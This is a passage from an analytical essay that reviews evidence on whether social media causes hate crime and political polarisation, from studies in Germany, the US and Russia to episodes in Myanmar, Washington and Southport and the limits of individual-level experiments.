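Studies of hate crime examine violence directly. In the best known, *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) asked whether anti-refugee posts on Facebook led to attacks in Germany, where more than a million asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016. They measured anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook by counting posts about refugees on the page of the far-right AfD, and compared towns where many people used Facebook with similar towns where fewer did.

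When posts about refugees became more common, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users. That pattern alone proves little, because a crime in the news could have led to both the posts and the attacks, and those towns might have reacted more strongly to it even without Facebook. So the researchers looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet was down.

In an invented example, two sets of towns with the same population suffer 6 and 4 attacks in a quiet week. The first set uses Facebook heavily. In a week full of anti-refugee posts, the numbers rise to 12 and 6, so the heavy-use towns have an extra rise of 6 − 2 = 4 attacks. If the posts are spreading the hostility, the extra rise should disappear when people can't read them. In a similar week with an outage, the numbers might be 8 and 6, a rise of 2 in both. Müller and Schwarz reported a similar pattern in a 2019 working paper,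 in which outages fully undid the link between Facebook use and attacks. They also found that the link was weaker when other big stories distracted people, and absent for posts on other subjects.

The study became famous in 2018, before it was finished, through a New York Times article. *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests* described Altena, a small town where a trainee firefighter had set fire to a house for refugees. It reported that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The researchers themselves attributed only about a tenth of the attacks to Facebook. Selection could explain much of the 50% difference, because the towns being compared differed in other ways, even after the researchers had allowed for wealth, far-right votes and past hate crime.

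One weakness is how the researchers measured Facebook use. Facebook doesn't publish its number of users in each town, so they relied on people who had interacted with certain pages and listed where they lived. The pages included the AfD's and, to measure ordinary use, that of the chocolate spread Nutella. People who interact with these pages and list their location may not be typical users.

The evidence from outages is harder to interpret. Germany had 3,335 attacks over about two years, or some 32 a week nationwide, so the researchers had few incidents from which to judge whether a pattern had vanished. Most platform outages also last only hours, which should weaken a weekly pattern without erasing it. The disappearance of the whole link therefore suggests that the estimate is noisy, even if its direction is right. Internet failures also cut off news sites and messaging apps, so they can't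 show that Facebook in particular was responsible. Outages may also have delayed some attacks to a later week rather than prevented them.

Still, selection alone can't easily explain the result, because a town's character doesn't change when a server fails. The study reasonably supports the idea that online hostility can affect when and where people already prone to violence carry out attacks, but it provides much less evidence about what made them prone to it.

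### Trump's tweets and Russia's hate crimes

In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz found that after Trump began his campaign in 2015, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose most in US counties where many people used Twitter. They used the same instrument for Twitter use as the study of Twitter and Trump's vote, the 2007 festival in Texas. The increase in hate crimes was roughly a third larger in a county with one standard deviation more Twitter use. Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted more hate crimes over the following days, and more coverage of Muslims on cable news.

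Trump might have been tweeting about events that would have provoked attacks anyway. The researchers therefore used another chance difference between days, which was that he tweeted more about Muslims when he played golf. His golf is unlikely to have affected hate crime in any other way. Even if that holds, the tweets also reached people through television, so part of their effect might not have come through Twitter.

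American hate-crime figures are poor because local police report to the FBI voluntarily and differ in how carefully they record motives. If police in the young, liberal counties that sent people to the festival became more alert to anti-Muslim crimes once Trump's campaign had made them a public issue, recorded crimes would rise even if actual crimes did not. Estimates using the same instrument suggest that Twitter both reduced Trump's vote and increased the crimes that his tweets supposedly encouraged. These findings are compatible, because moderates in a county could turn against Trump while a few other residents were encouraged by him.

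In Russia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the social network VK had increased attacks on ethnic minorities, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before VK existed. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which fits the idea that VK helped people with similar hatreds to find each other. Their survey also suggested that VK had made young and less educated people more xenophobic, so persuasion may have played a part too.

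Bursztyn and colleagues also used the home towns of Pavel Durov's fellow students as their instrument, so the doubts raised by the miscoded cities apply to the size of this effect too. The difference between nationalist and other cities is more informative than any single estimate. Like the German and American results, it suggests that social media increases hatred where it is already common and has little effect elsewhere.

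### Myanmar, Washington and Southport

The best-known evidence comes from particular episodes. Investigators can often establish in detail who posted what, when, and who turned up, but they can't observe what would have happened that week without the platform.

Myanmar's army ran covert propaganda on Facebook through pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other harmless subjects. Facebook removed the commander-in-chief's account in August 2018 and conceded later that year that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. This is strong evidence of incitement. But soldiers acting on orders carried out most of the 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya, and deadly violence against the Rohingya had also broken out in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access. Facebook is more likely to have helped make the army's campaign acceptable to the public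 than to have caused the army to start it.

A smaller episode in 2014 shows how hard it is to isolate the platform's role. After a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook, riots broke out in the city of Mandalay and two people died. The violence subsided after the authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, and either measure could have been responsible.

Facebook's own researchers came closer to identifying a mechanism. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 on an internal presentation from 2016, which stated that 64% of people who joined extremist groups had done so because of Facebook's recommendation tools. The company had data on how each person arrived, which outsiders lack. But some of those people would have joined without a recommendation, which is the problem the YouTube studies tried to solve. Only an experiment that switched off recommendations for a random set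 of users would show how many. Facebook later stopped recommending political groups.

The coordination of the attack on the US Capitol is unusually well documented. After the 2020 election, a Facebook group called "Stop the Steal" gained more than 300,000 members in about a day before the company removed it. On 19 December Trump tweeted an invitation to a protest in Washington on 6 January. According to the congressional committee that investigated the attack, organisers who had a permit for a rally later in January moved it to that date, and leaders of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, set up a new chapter for the event. Both groups acted within days of the tweet, so it almost certainly affected when and where people gathered. It is much less clear that they would have stayed at home without Twitter, because Trump could have announced the rally on television.

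The British riots of 2024 began after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport on 29 July. Within hours, false posts spread that gave him a made-up Muslim name and called him an asylum seeker. He had been born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked the town's mosque, and riots spread to other English towns and to Belfast, with attacks on hotels that housed asylum seekers. The choice of a mosque in Southport closely fits the rumour, which supports the idea that the rumour helped to direct the anger. But the police quickly said that the name was false, a judge allowed the press to publish the real one on 1 August, and the worst rioting came on the weekend of 3 and 4 August. Either the correction didn't reach the rioters or they no longer cared. The police inspectorate found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned the disorder, and listed deprivation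 and falling trust in the police among its causes.

British courts jailed several people for what they had posted during the riots. To convict someone of stirring up racial hatred, prosecutors must show that the words were threatening, abusive or insulting, and that the person intended to stir up hatred or the words were likely to. They don't have to show that anyone acted on the words, so a conviction for incitement doesn't settle whether the post caused any violence.

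Episodes like these also enter the debate only because violence followed. False rumours about crimes by migrants circulate constantly, and most do not lead to a riot. To estimate how much a rumour raises the risk, a researcher would also need to count the rumours that led to no violence, but nobody keeps a record of them.

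## From effects on individuals to effects on a society

Most experiments on feeds, advertisements and deactivation have found small effects on political attitudes, or no detectable ones. To judge what this means for a country, we need to know how large an effect each study could have missed, and whether an effect on a few thousand scattered volunteers is a good guide to what happens when most of a population uses a platform.

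### What a null result leaves open

*Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, published by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes the 2020 deactivation study. Its title is more definite than the data justify, because "didn't budge" matches only one end of the interval for affective polarisation, which ran from a fall of 0.062 SD to no change.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) is more carefully worded, referring to "little evidence" of harm from the platforms' key features alone. But a study can find little evidence of an effect because it is imprecise.

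In the experiment that showed people fewer like-minded posts, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight main outcomes. An effect slightly smaller than that would still be large compared with how fast Americans have been growing apart. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, estimate that the gap between Americans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other has widened by 0.56 points a year since 1978. The SD of that gap in 1978 was 26.7 points, so the trend is 0.56 ÷ 26.7, or 0.021 SD a year. An effect of just under 0.12 SD would equal more than five years of that trend.

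The experiment was much more precise for affective polarisation, though. The figure of 0.12 has to cover the least precise of the eight outcomes, a combined measure of people's votes and their opinions of candidates. The smallest effect on affective polarisation that the sample could reliably detect was 0.019 SD, or less than one year of the trend. A critic who says the study would have missed five years' worth of affective polarisation is therefore using the bound for a different outcome.

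### Converting an effect into years

Researchers often express their results in years of polarisation because few readers have an intuitive sense of standard deviations. The conversion depends heavily on choices that headlines rarely mention.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes of 2.11 and 2.48 degrees in their X experiment with 3 and 3.6 years. Those figures imply a trend of about 0.69 degrees a year, which matches the average annual increase in the gap between Americans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other, from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Fitting a line through all 17 American surveys gives 0.56 a year, which turns the same results into 3.8 and 4.4 years. The gap has widened faster since 2000, by 0.93 a year, and at that rate the results equal 2.3 and 2.7 years. These calculations are all correct, but Piccardi's team asked only about warmth towards the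 other party, which has fallen by 0.62 points a year, so perhaps the fairest answer is 3.4 and 4.0 years.

Switching from degrees to SDs can change the answer even more. The experiment that tested five new feed rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit reported its pooled result both ways:

0.027 SD ÷ 0.021 SD a year = 1.3 years

1.5 degrees ÷ 0.56 degrees a year = 2.7 years

The two figures conflict partly because they measure different things. The 1.5-degree figure covers only warmth, while the 0.027 SD figure also covers people's comfort with having friends in each party, which may have changed less.

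The other cause is that the two calculations use different SDs. The trend of 0.021 uses the spread of feelings in 1978, while an experiment usually divides by the spread among its own participants. If people now differ more in how they feel about the parties, the same change in degrees is a smaller fraction of an SD. For example, if the SD among participants were 35 degrees (an invented figure), a change of 1.5 degrees would be 0.043 SD, or 2.0 years of the trend. Degrees are therefore safer for comparisons with the past, as long as both surveys asked the same question.

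Whichever unit researchers use, expressing an effect as years of the national trend shows only how large it is. The national trend has lasted, whereas Piccardi's team surveyed people one day after the experiment ended.

### From one percentage point to a state's result

Effects on an election can be measured in votes, but the arithmetic still needs care. Suppose a fifth of voters use a platform, and it shifts one candidate's share among them by one percentage point. In a group of 1,000 voters, 200 use the platform and two of them change sides.

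change in the candidate's share = 0.2 × 1 point = 0.2 points

change in the margin = 2 × 0.2 points = 0.4 points

The margin moves twice as far because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the platform instead persuaded two people who would have stayed at home to vote, the margin would move by about 0.2.

In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points, Arizona by 0.31 and Wisconsin by 0.63. If the margin in every state had shifted 0.4 points towards Donald Trump, Trump would have won Georgia and Arizona, but Biden would still have won the presidency with 279 electoral votes. Trump would have needed Wisconsin as well to tie the electoral vote, which would have taken a shift of about 1.6 points among the platform's users.

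By coincidence, 1.6 points is also the smallest effect on vote choice that Nyhan and colleagues designed their experiment to detect among likely voters, with a sample of about 24,000. Far more than a fifth of American voters use Facebook, so a smaller shift among them would have been enough to change the result. An experiment of this size can therefore find no effect without ruling out one that could have decided the election.

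In a close election, a small shift in votes caused by a social media platform could decide the result, but that possibility is weak evidence that it did. The shift would have to favour the same candidate in each of the closest states, whereas most platforms carry messages from both sides. When a state's margin is 0.24 points, dozens of other things could also have changed the result, from a candidate's travel schedule to a change in the rules on postal votes. People who argue that social media swung an election need evidence of a net effect in one direction.

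### What one person's experiment leaves out

Even a perfectly precise experiment on individuals may not show how a platform affects society. In nearly all the trials so far, a few people change what they see while everyone around them carries on as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the effects measured this way are usually smaller than the platform's effect on society as a whole.

The clearest statement of the problem comes from a debate about teenagers' mental health. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes two quantities:

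local effect = outcome if only this person quits − outcome if nobody quits

global effect = outcome if everybody quits − outcome if nobody quits

Felton compares the difference to smoking in a badly ventilated block of flats. If one resident gives up, she still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so her health improves less than it would if they all gave up. He adds that he isn't suggesting social media is as harmful as smoking.

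The same reasoning applies to politics. Suppose that using a platform makes a person 1 point more hostile to the other party, and that having friends who use it adds another 3 points, because they talk over dinner about what they have read. An experiment that takes one person off the platform would measure an effect of 1 point, but if everyone left, each person's hostility would fall by 4 points.

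In that case, if the experiment's participants live far apart and never meet, they don't affect each other, and comparing them gives a correct estimate of the local effect. But it would be a mistake to report the 1 point as the platform's effect on the country.

### Votes that spread between friends

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of spillover in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message encouraging people to vote at the top of 60 million adults' feeds. The message included a link to find their polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million people to public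 voting records.

People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. Without the faces, the message made no difference. The voting records came from states with about 40% of registered voters, so the direct effect was about 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or 60,000 extra votes.

To find the indirect effect, the researchers compared people whose friends had seen the message with people whose friends had not. Friends usually resemble each other, which would normally bias this comparison, but the experiment had chosen at random who saw the message. Each close friend who saw it made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The average user had about ten close friends, the people they interacted with most on the site, and another 139 friends who had no detectable influence on whether they voted. In total,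 the influence of close friends produced about 280,000 further votes, nearly five times the direct effect.

A simple comparison between the groups would have missed those 280,000 votes. Facebook had shown the message with the faces to 98% of users, so nearly all the friends of people in the control group had seen it. Turnout rose in the control group too, so the increase cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one group's turnout from the other's.

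However, the indirect estimate is less certain than the direct one. To see what estimates chance alone could produce, the researchers simulated the same network many times with the messages shuffled at random, and 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points per close friend. The study's estimate of 0.224 is only a little outside that range, and estimates that barely pass such a test tend to be too high.

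A repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election found a smaller effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the message brought out about 90,000 voters directly and another 180,000 through close friends. The direct effect was 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44, and was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010.

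The researchers also tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories lower in the feed about friends who had voted. The banner's effect spread to close friends, but they found no sign that the stories' effect did. The stories looked much more like normal posts than the banner did, so the banner result may not apply to ordinary political content. Voting is also easy for friends to see, discuss and copy, and neither experiment shows that hostility or false beliefs spread from friend to friend at a similar rate.

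### Leaving is different from never having joined

As the language app example showed, quitting may not reverse the effects of years of use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's present state depends on its history.

An ideal test would take people who had never used social media and randomly assign some of them to start. Felton points out that a trial of quitting needs entirely different participants, because people who already use social media cannot join for the first time again. Non-users are now so few and unusual that the closest substitute is the X experiment, in which switching the algorithm on shifted opinions and switching it off did not shift them back.

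One finding is evidence against a strong version of this argument. If Facebook had already had most of its effect on long-standing users, an experiment on the feed should affect newer users more. Nyhan and colleagues found no such difference by age or by years since joining. But that comparison was exploratory, and by 2020 even the newer users had probably seen plenty of partisan content elsewhere.

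Hysteresis also affects whom platform regulation would help. If leaving a platform doesn't undo the harm, a restriction would do more for people who haven't joined yet than for current users.

### Three months compared with fifteen years

The length of an experiment also matters because the first effects of stopping something can differ from the long-term effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smoking. If researchers made long-term smokers stop for two weeks, the smokers would become irritable and gain weight, and a careless reader might conclude that cigarettes are a safe way to stay calm and slim.

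How much a short trial misses depends on whether effects fade. Suppose first that they don't, and that Facebook caused half of the growth in American affective polarisation after 2000. At the faster estimated rate for that period, 0.035 SD a year, Facebook would have added about 0.017 SD a year. An experiment that removed this whole effect for three months would prevent only about 0.004 SD of growth. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.019 SD, so it would almost certainly have missed one this small.

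Now suppose that effects fade quickly. In the experiments on persuasive chatbots, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. If each month's reading added the same amount, and 40% of the accumulated total survived into the next month, the total would level off:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1.67 times one month's effect

If 40% of the accumulated effect remained after each month without the platform, 94% of it would be gone after three months (1 − 0.4³). A three-month experiment would then measure nearly all of the effect of fifteen years of use.

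The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some of an effect may fade while the rest becomes a settled opinion. Longer trials would help, because an effect that kept growing from the third month to the twelfth would show that the effects of exposure accumulate. Even the experiment with five new rankings changed people's feeds for at most about four and a half months. Felton notes that a longer trial of quitting could also find a smaller effect, if part of the early benefit comes from novelty.

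### When politicians and newspapers change too

Social media may also change the behaviour of people who supply political content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study in which Jeremy Frimer and others measured a 23% rise in incivility in American politicians' tweets. Frimer's team attributed part of the rise to politicians learning that rude posts earned them more likes and shares. Felton gives newspapers as a similar example. If gloomy stories spread further on social media, editors have a reason to publish more of them, and newspaper readers who don't use social media will see them too.

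No experiment on individual users can detect this, because the treatment and control groups have the same politicians and newspapers. As with comparisons between towns, an effect that reaches everyone equally cancels out when one group's results are subtracted from the other's.

But effects that experiments cannot measure are also easy to exaggerate. The study of American politicians' tweets was observational, and the politicians had many reasons to become ruder in those years, including the example set by Trump. Institutions can also adapt in helpful ways. Felton suggests that widespread use may push companies to remove harmful content, or may create demand for tools that limit time online.

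### Why the effect on society could be smaller

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that the opposite error is also possible. Their example is Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections written by users to misleading posts. Notes have a large effect on the posts that carry them, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 election predicted that they would hardly change how much misinformation people saw, because influential accounts spread most of it before a note appeared or in posts that never got one. Later observational work found that notes did appear too slowly to reduce engagement with misinformation significantly.

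If a platform helps one party, the other can copy that party's methods. A man angered by an hour on Facebook may provoke his wife into defending the other side. Spillovers like these would make the effect on a whole country smaller than the sum of the effects on its people. Nobody has measured them any better than the spillovers that would make it larger.

Pointing out what a study might have missed doesn't show that it missed anything. But we can estimate how much the experiments would need to have missed. At the faster rate, affective polarisation grew by about 0.70 SD between 2000 and 2020. For Facebook to have caused half of that, its total effect would have to be about 0.35 SD, or 11 times the 0.031 SD that the deactivation study estimated. In the 2010 turnout experiment, which produced an unusually large spillover, the total effect was a little under six times the direct one. Spillover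 of that size would account for only about half of the gap between 0.031 and 0.35 SD, and lasting effects and changes in politicians' behaviour would have to account for the rest. This is possible, but only if several unproven effects are large and all increase polarisation.

### Twelve countries, one kind of technology

If social media polarises whole societies in ways that individual experiments can't detect, the effect should appear in national trends. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies. The table shows how much affective polarisation rose or fell per decade, in points on a 100-point scale.

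| Country | Whole period | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

Polarisation fell in six of the twelve countries over the whole period, which starts between 1967 and 1993 depending on the country. In an earlier version covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that the trends fitted explanations specific to the United States, such as partisan cable news, better than universal ones, such as the arrival of the internet. They left that conclusion out of the published version's abstract, but still found that polarisation did not rise faster in countries where the share of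 people getting news online grew faster.

The right-hand column is the most relevant to social media, and it is less reassuring. After 2000, polarisation rose in ten of the twelve countries. In the United States the rate of increase more than tripled, though the researchers split the trend at 2000, six years before Facebook opened to the general public.

The differences between countries are still hard to explain if platforms are the main cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put social media use at over 80% of the population in northern Europe and 70% in North America, yet Norway's polarisation has barely changed since 2000. If platforms had polarised Norwegians as fast as Americans, something else must have offset nearly all of that effect. It is more plausible that social media worsens polarisation where something else has already started it, such as a two-party system whose leaders are moving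 apart.

The comparison can't settle the matter, because the data are thin. Japan, Switzerland and Sweden each have only three surveys after 2000, and the researchers could reliably distinguish only the trends in Australia, Norway and Germany from the American one. The American series ends in 2020. The factor most closely associated with rising polarisation was a widening gap between the parties' politicians. This gap may be an alternative explanation to social media or, if politicians have adapted to social media, partly a result of it. In the United States, however, politicians began to move apart decades before social media existed.

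### Randomising whole communities

A better experiment would divide a social network into clusters, with many friendships inside each cluster and few between them, and give every member of a cluster the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies have long known about spillover and have developed this method for testing their own products. The experiments Meta ran with academics in 2020 randomised individuals instead.

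Part of the reason may be cost, since people in the same community resemble each other and each extra person therefore adds less information. Suppose that 2% of the variation in attitudes lies between towns, and that researchers assign 200 towns with 100 participants each. The 20,000 people are then worth:

20,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.02) = about 6,700 independent people

If the researchers assigned 20,000 individuals separately, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 0.04 SD. If they assigned 200 towns instead, it would be about 0.07 SD. They would need about 1,000 towns to detect an effect of 0.03 SD, a size often found in studies of affective polarisation.

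Smaller groups may be enough for some questions. In the 2010 turnout experiment, only close friends influenced whether a person voted, so a trial that treated people together with their ten closest friends might have captured most of the spillover. Felton suggests a trial of this kind and also describes a two-stage design, in which researchers randomly choose which communities to treat and then which people within them. Researchers could then measure the spillover separately by comparing untreated people in treated communities with people in untreated communities.

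The closest attempt so far to test what happens when people leave social media together comes from Indonesia. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) describes a trial that Princeton University funded and the polling firm SMRC helped to run. The trial randomly assigned 1,502 social media users from 30 provincial capitals to three groups. One group was asked to give up social media for a month, another to do so with everyone in their households, and the third to carry on as usual. Mental health improved in both groups that were asked to stop. Felton, citing what appears to be the same trial, says it offers suggestive evidence that people benefit more when others stop with them, although only about a third of the other household members did.

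The Indonesian trial measured anxiety, depression, sleep and life satisfaction, but not politics. Other experiments have come closer to political questions, although none tested a whole platform. In the Mexican experiment, advertisements about local governments' records varied by municipality. A recent Reddit experiment on who takes part in political arguments assigned entire discussion forums to different conditions. CSMaP's *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a trial in 23 countries in which people will cut down on social media individually, so it won't measure what would happen if their friends did the same.

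Age limits on social media may give researchers an accidental test of its political effects. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, and other countries are considering age limits. Felton expects such laws to help researchers because they affect whole groups of friends at once and delay joining, which trials that ask people to quit can't do. Researchers could eventually compare the political views of people who were just young enough for the ban to apply with those of people who were just too old. But the two groups would mix at school and at home, and many under-16s will find a way round the rules, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.
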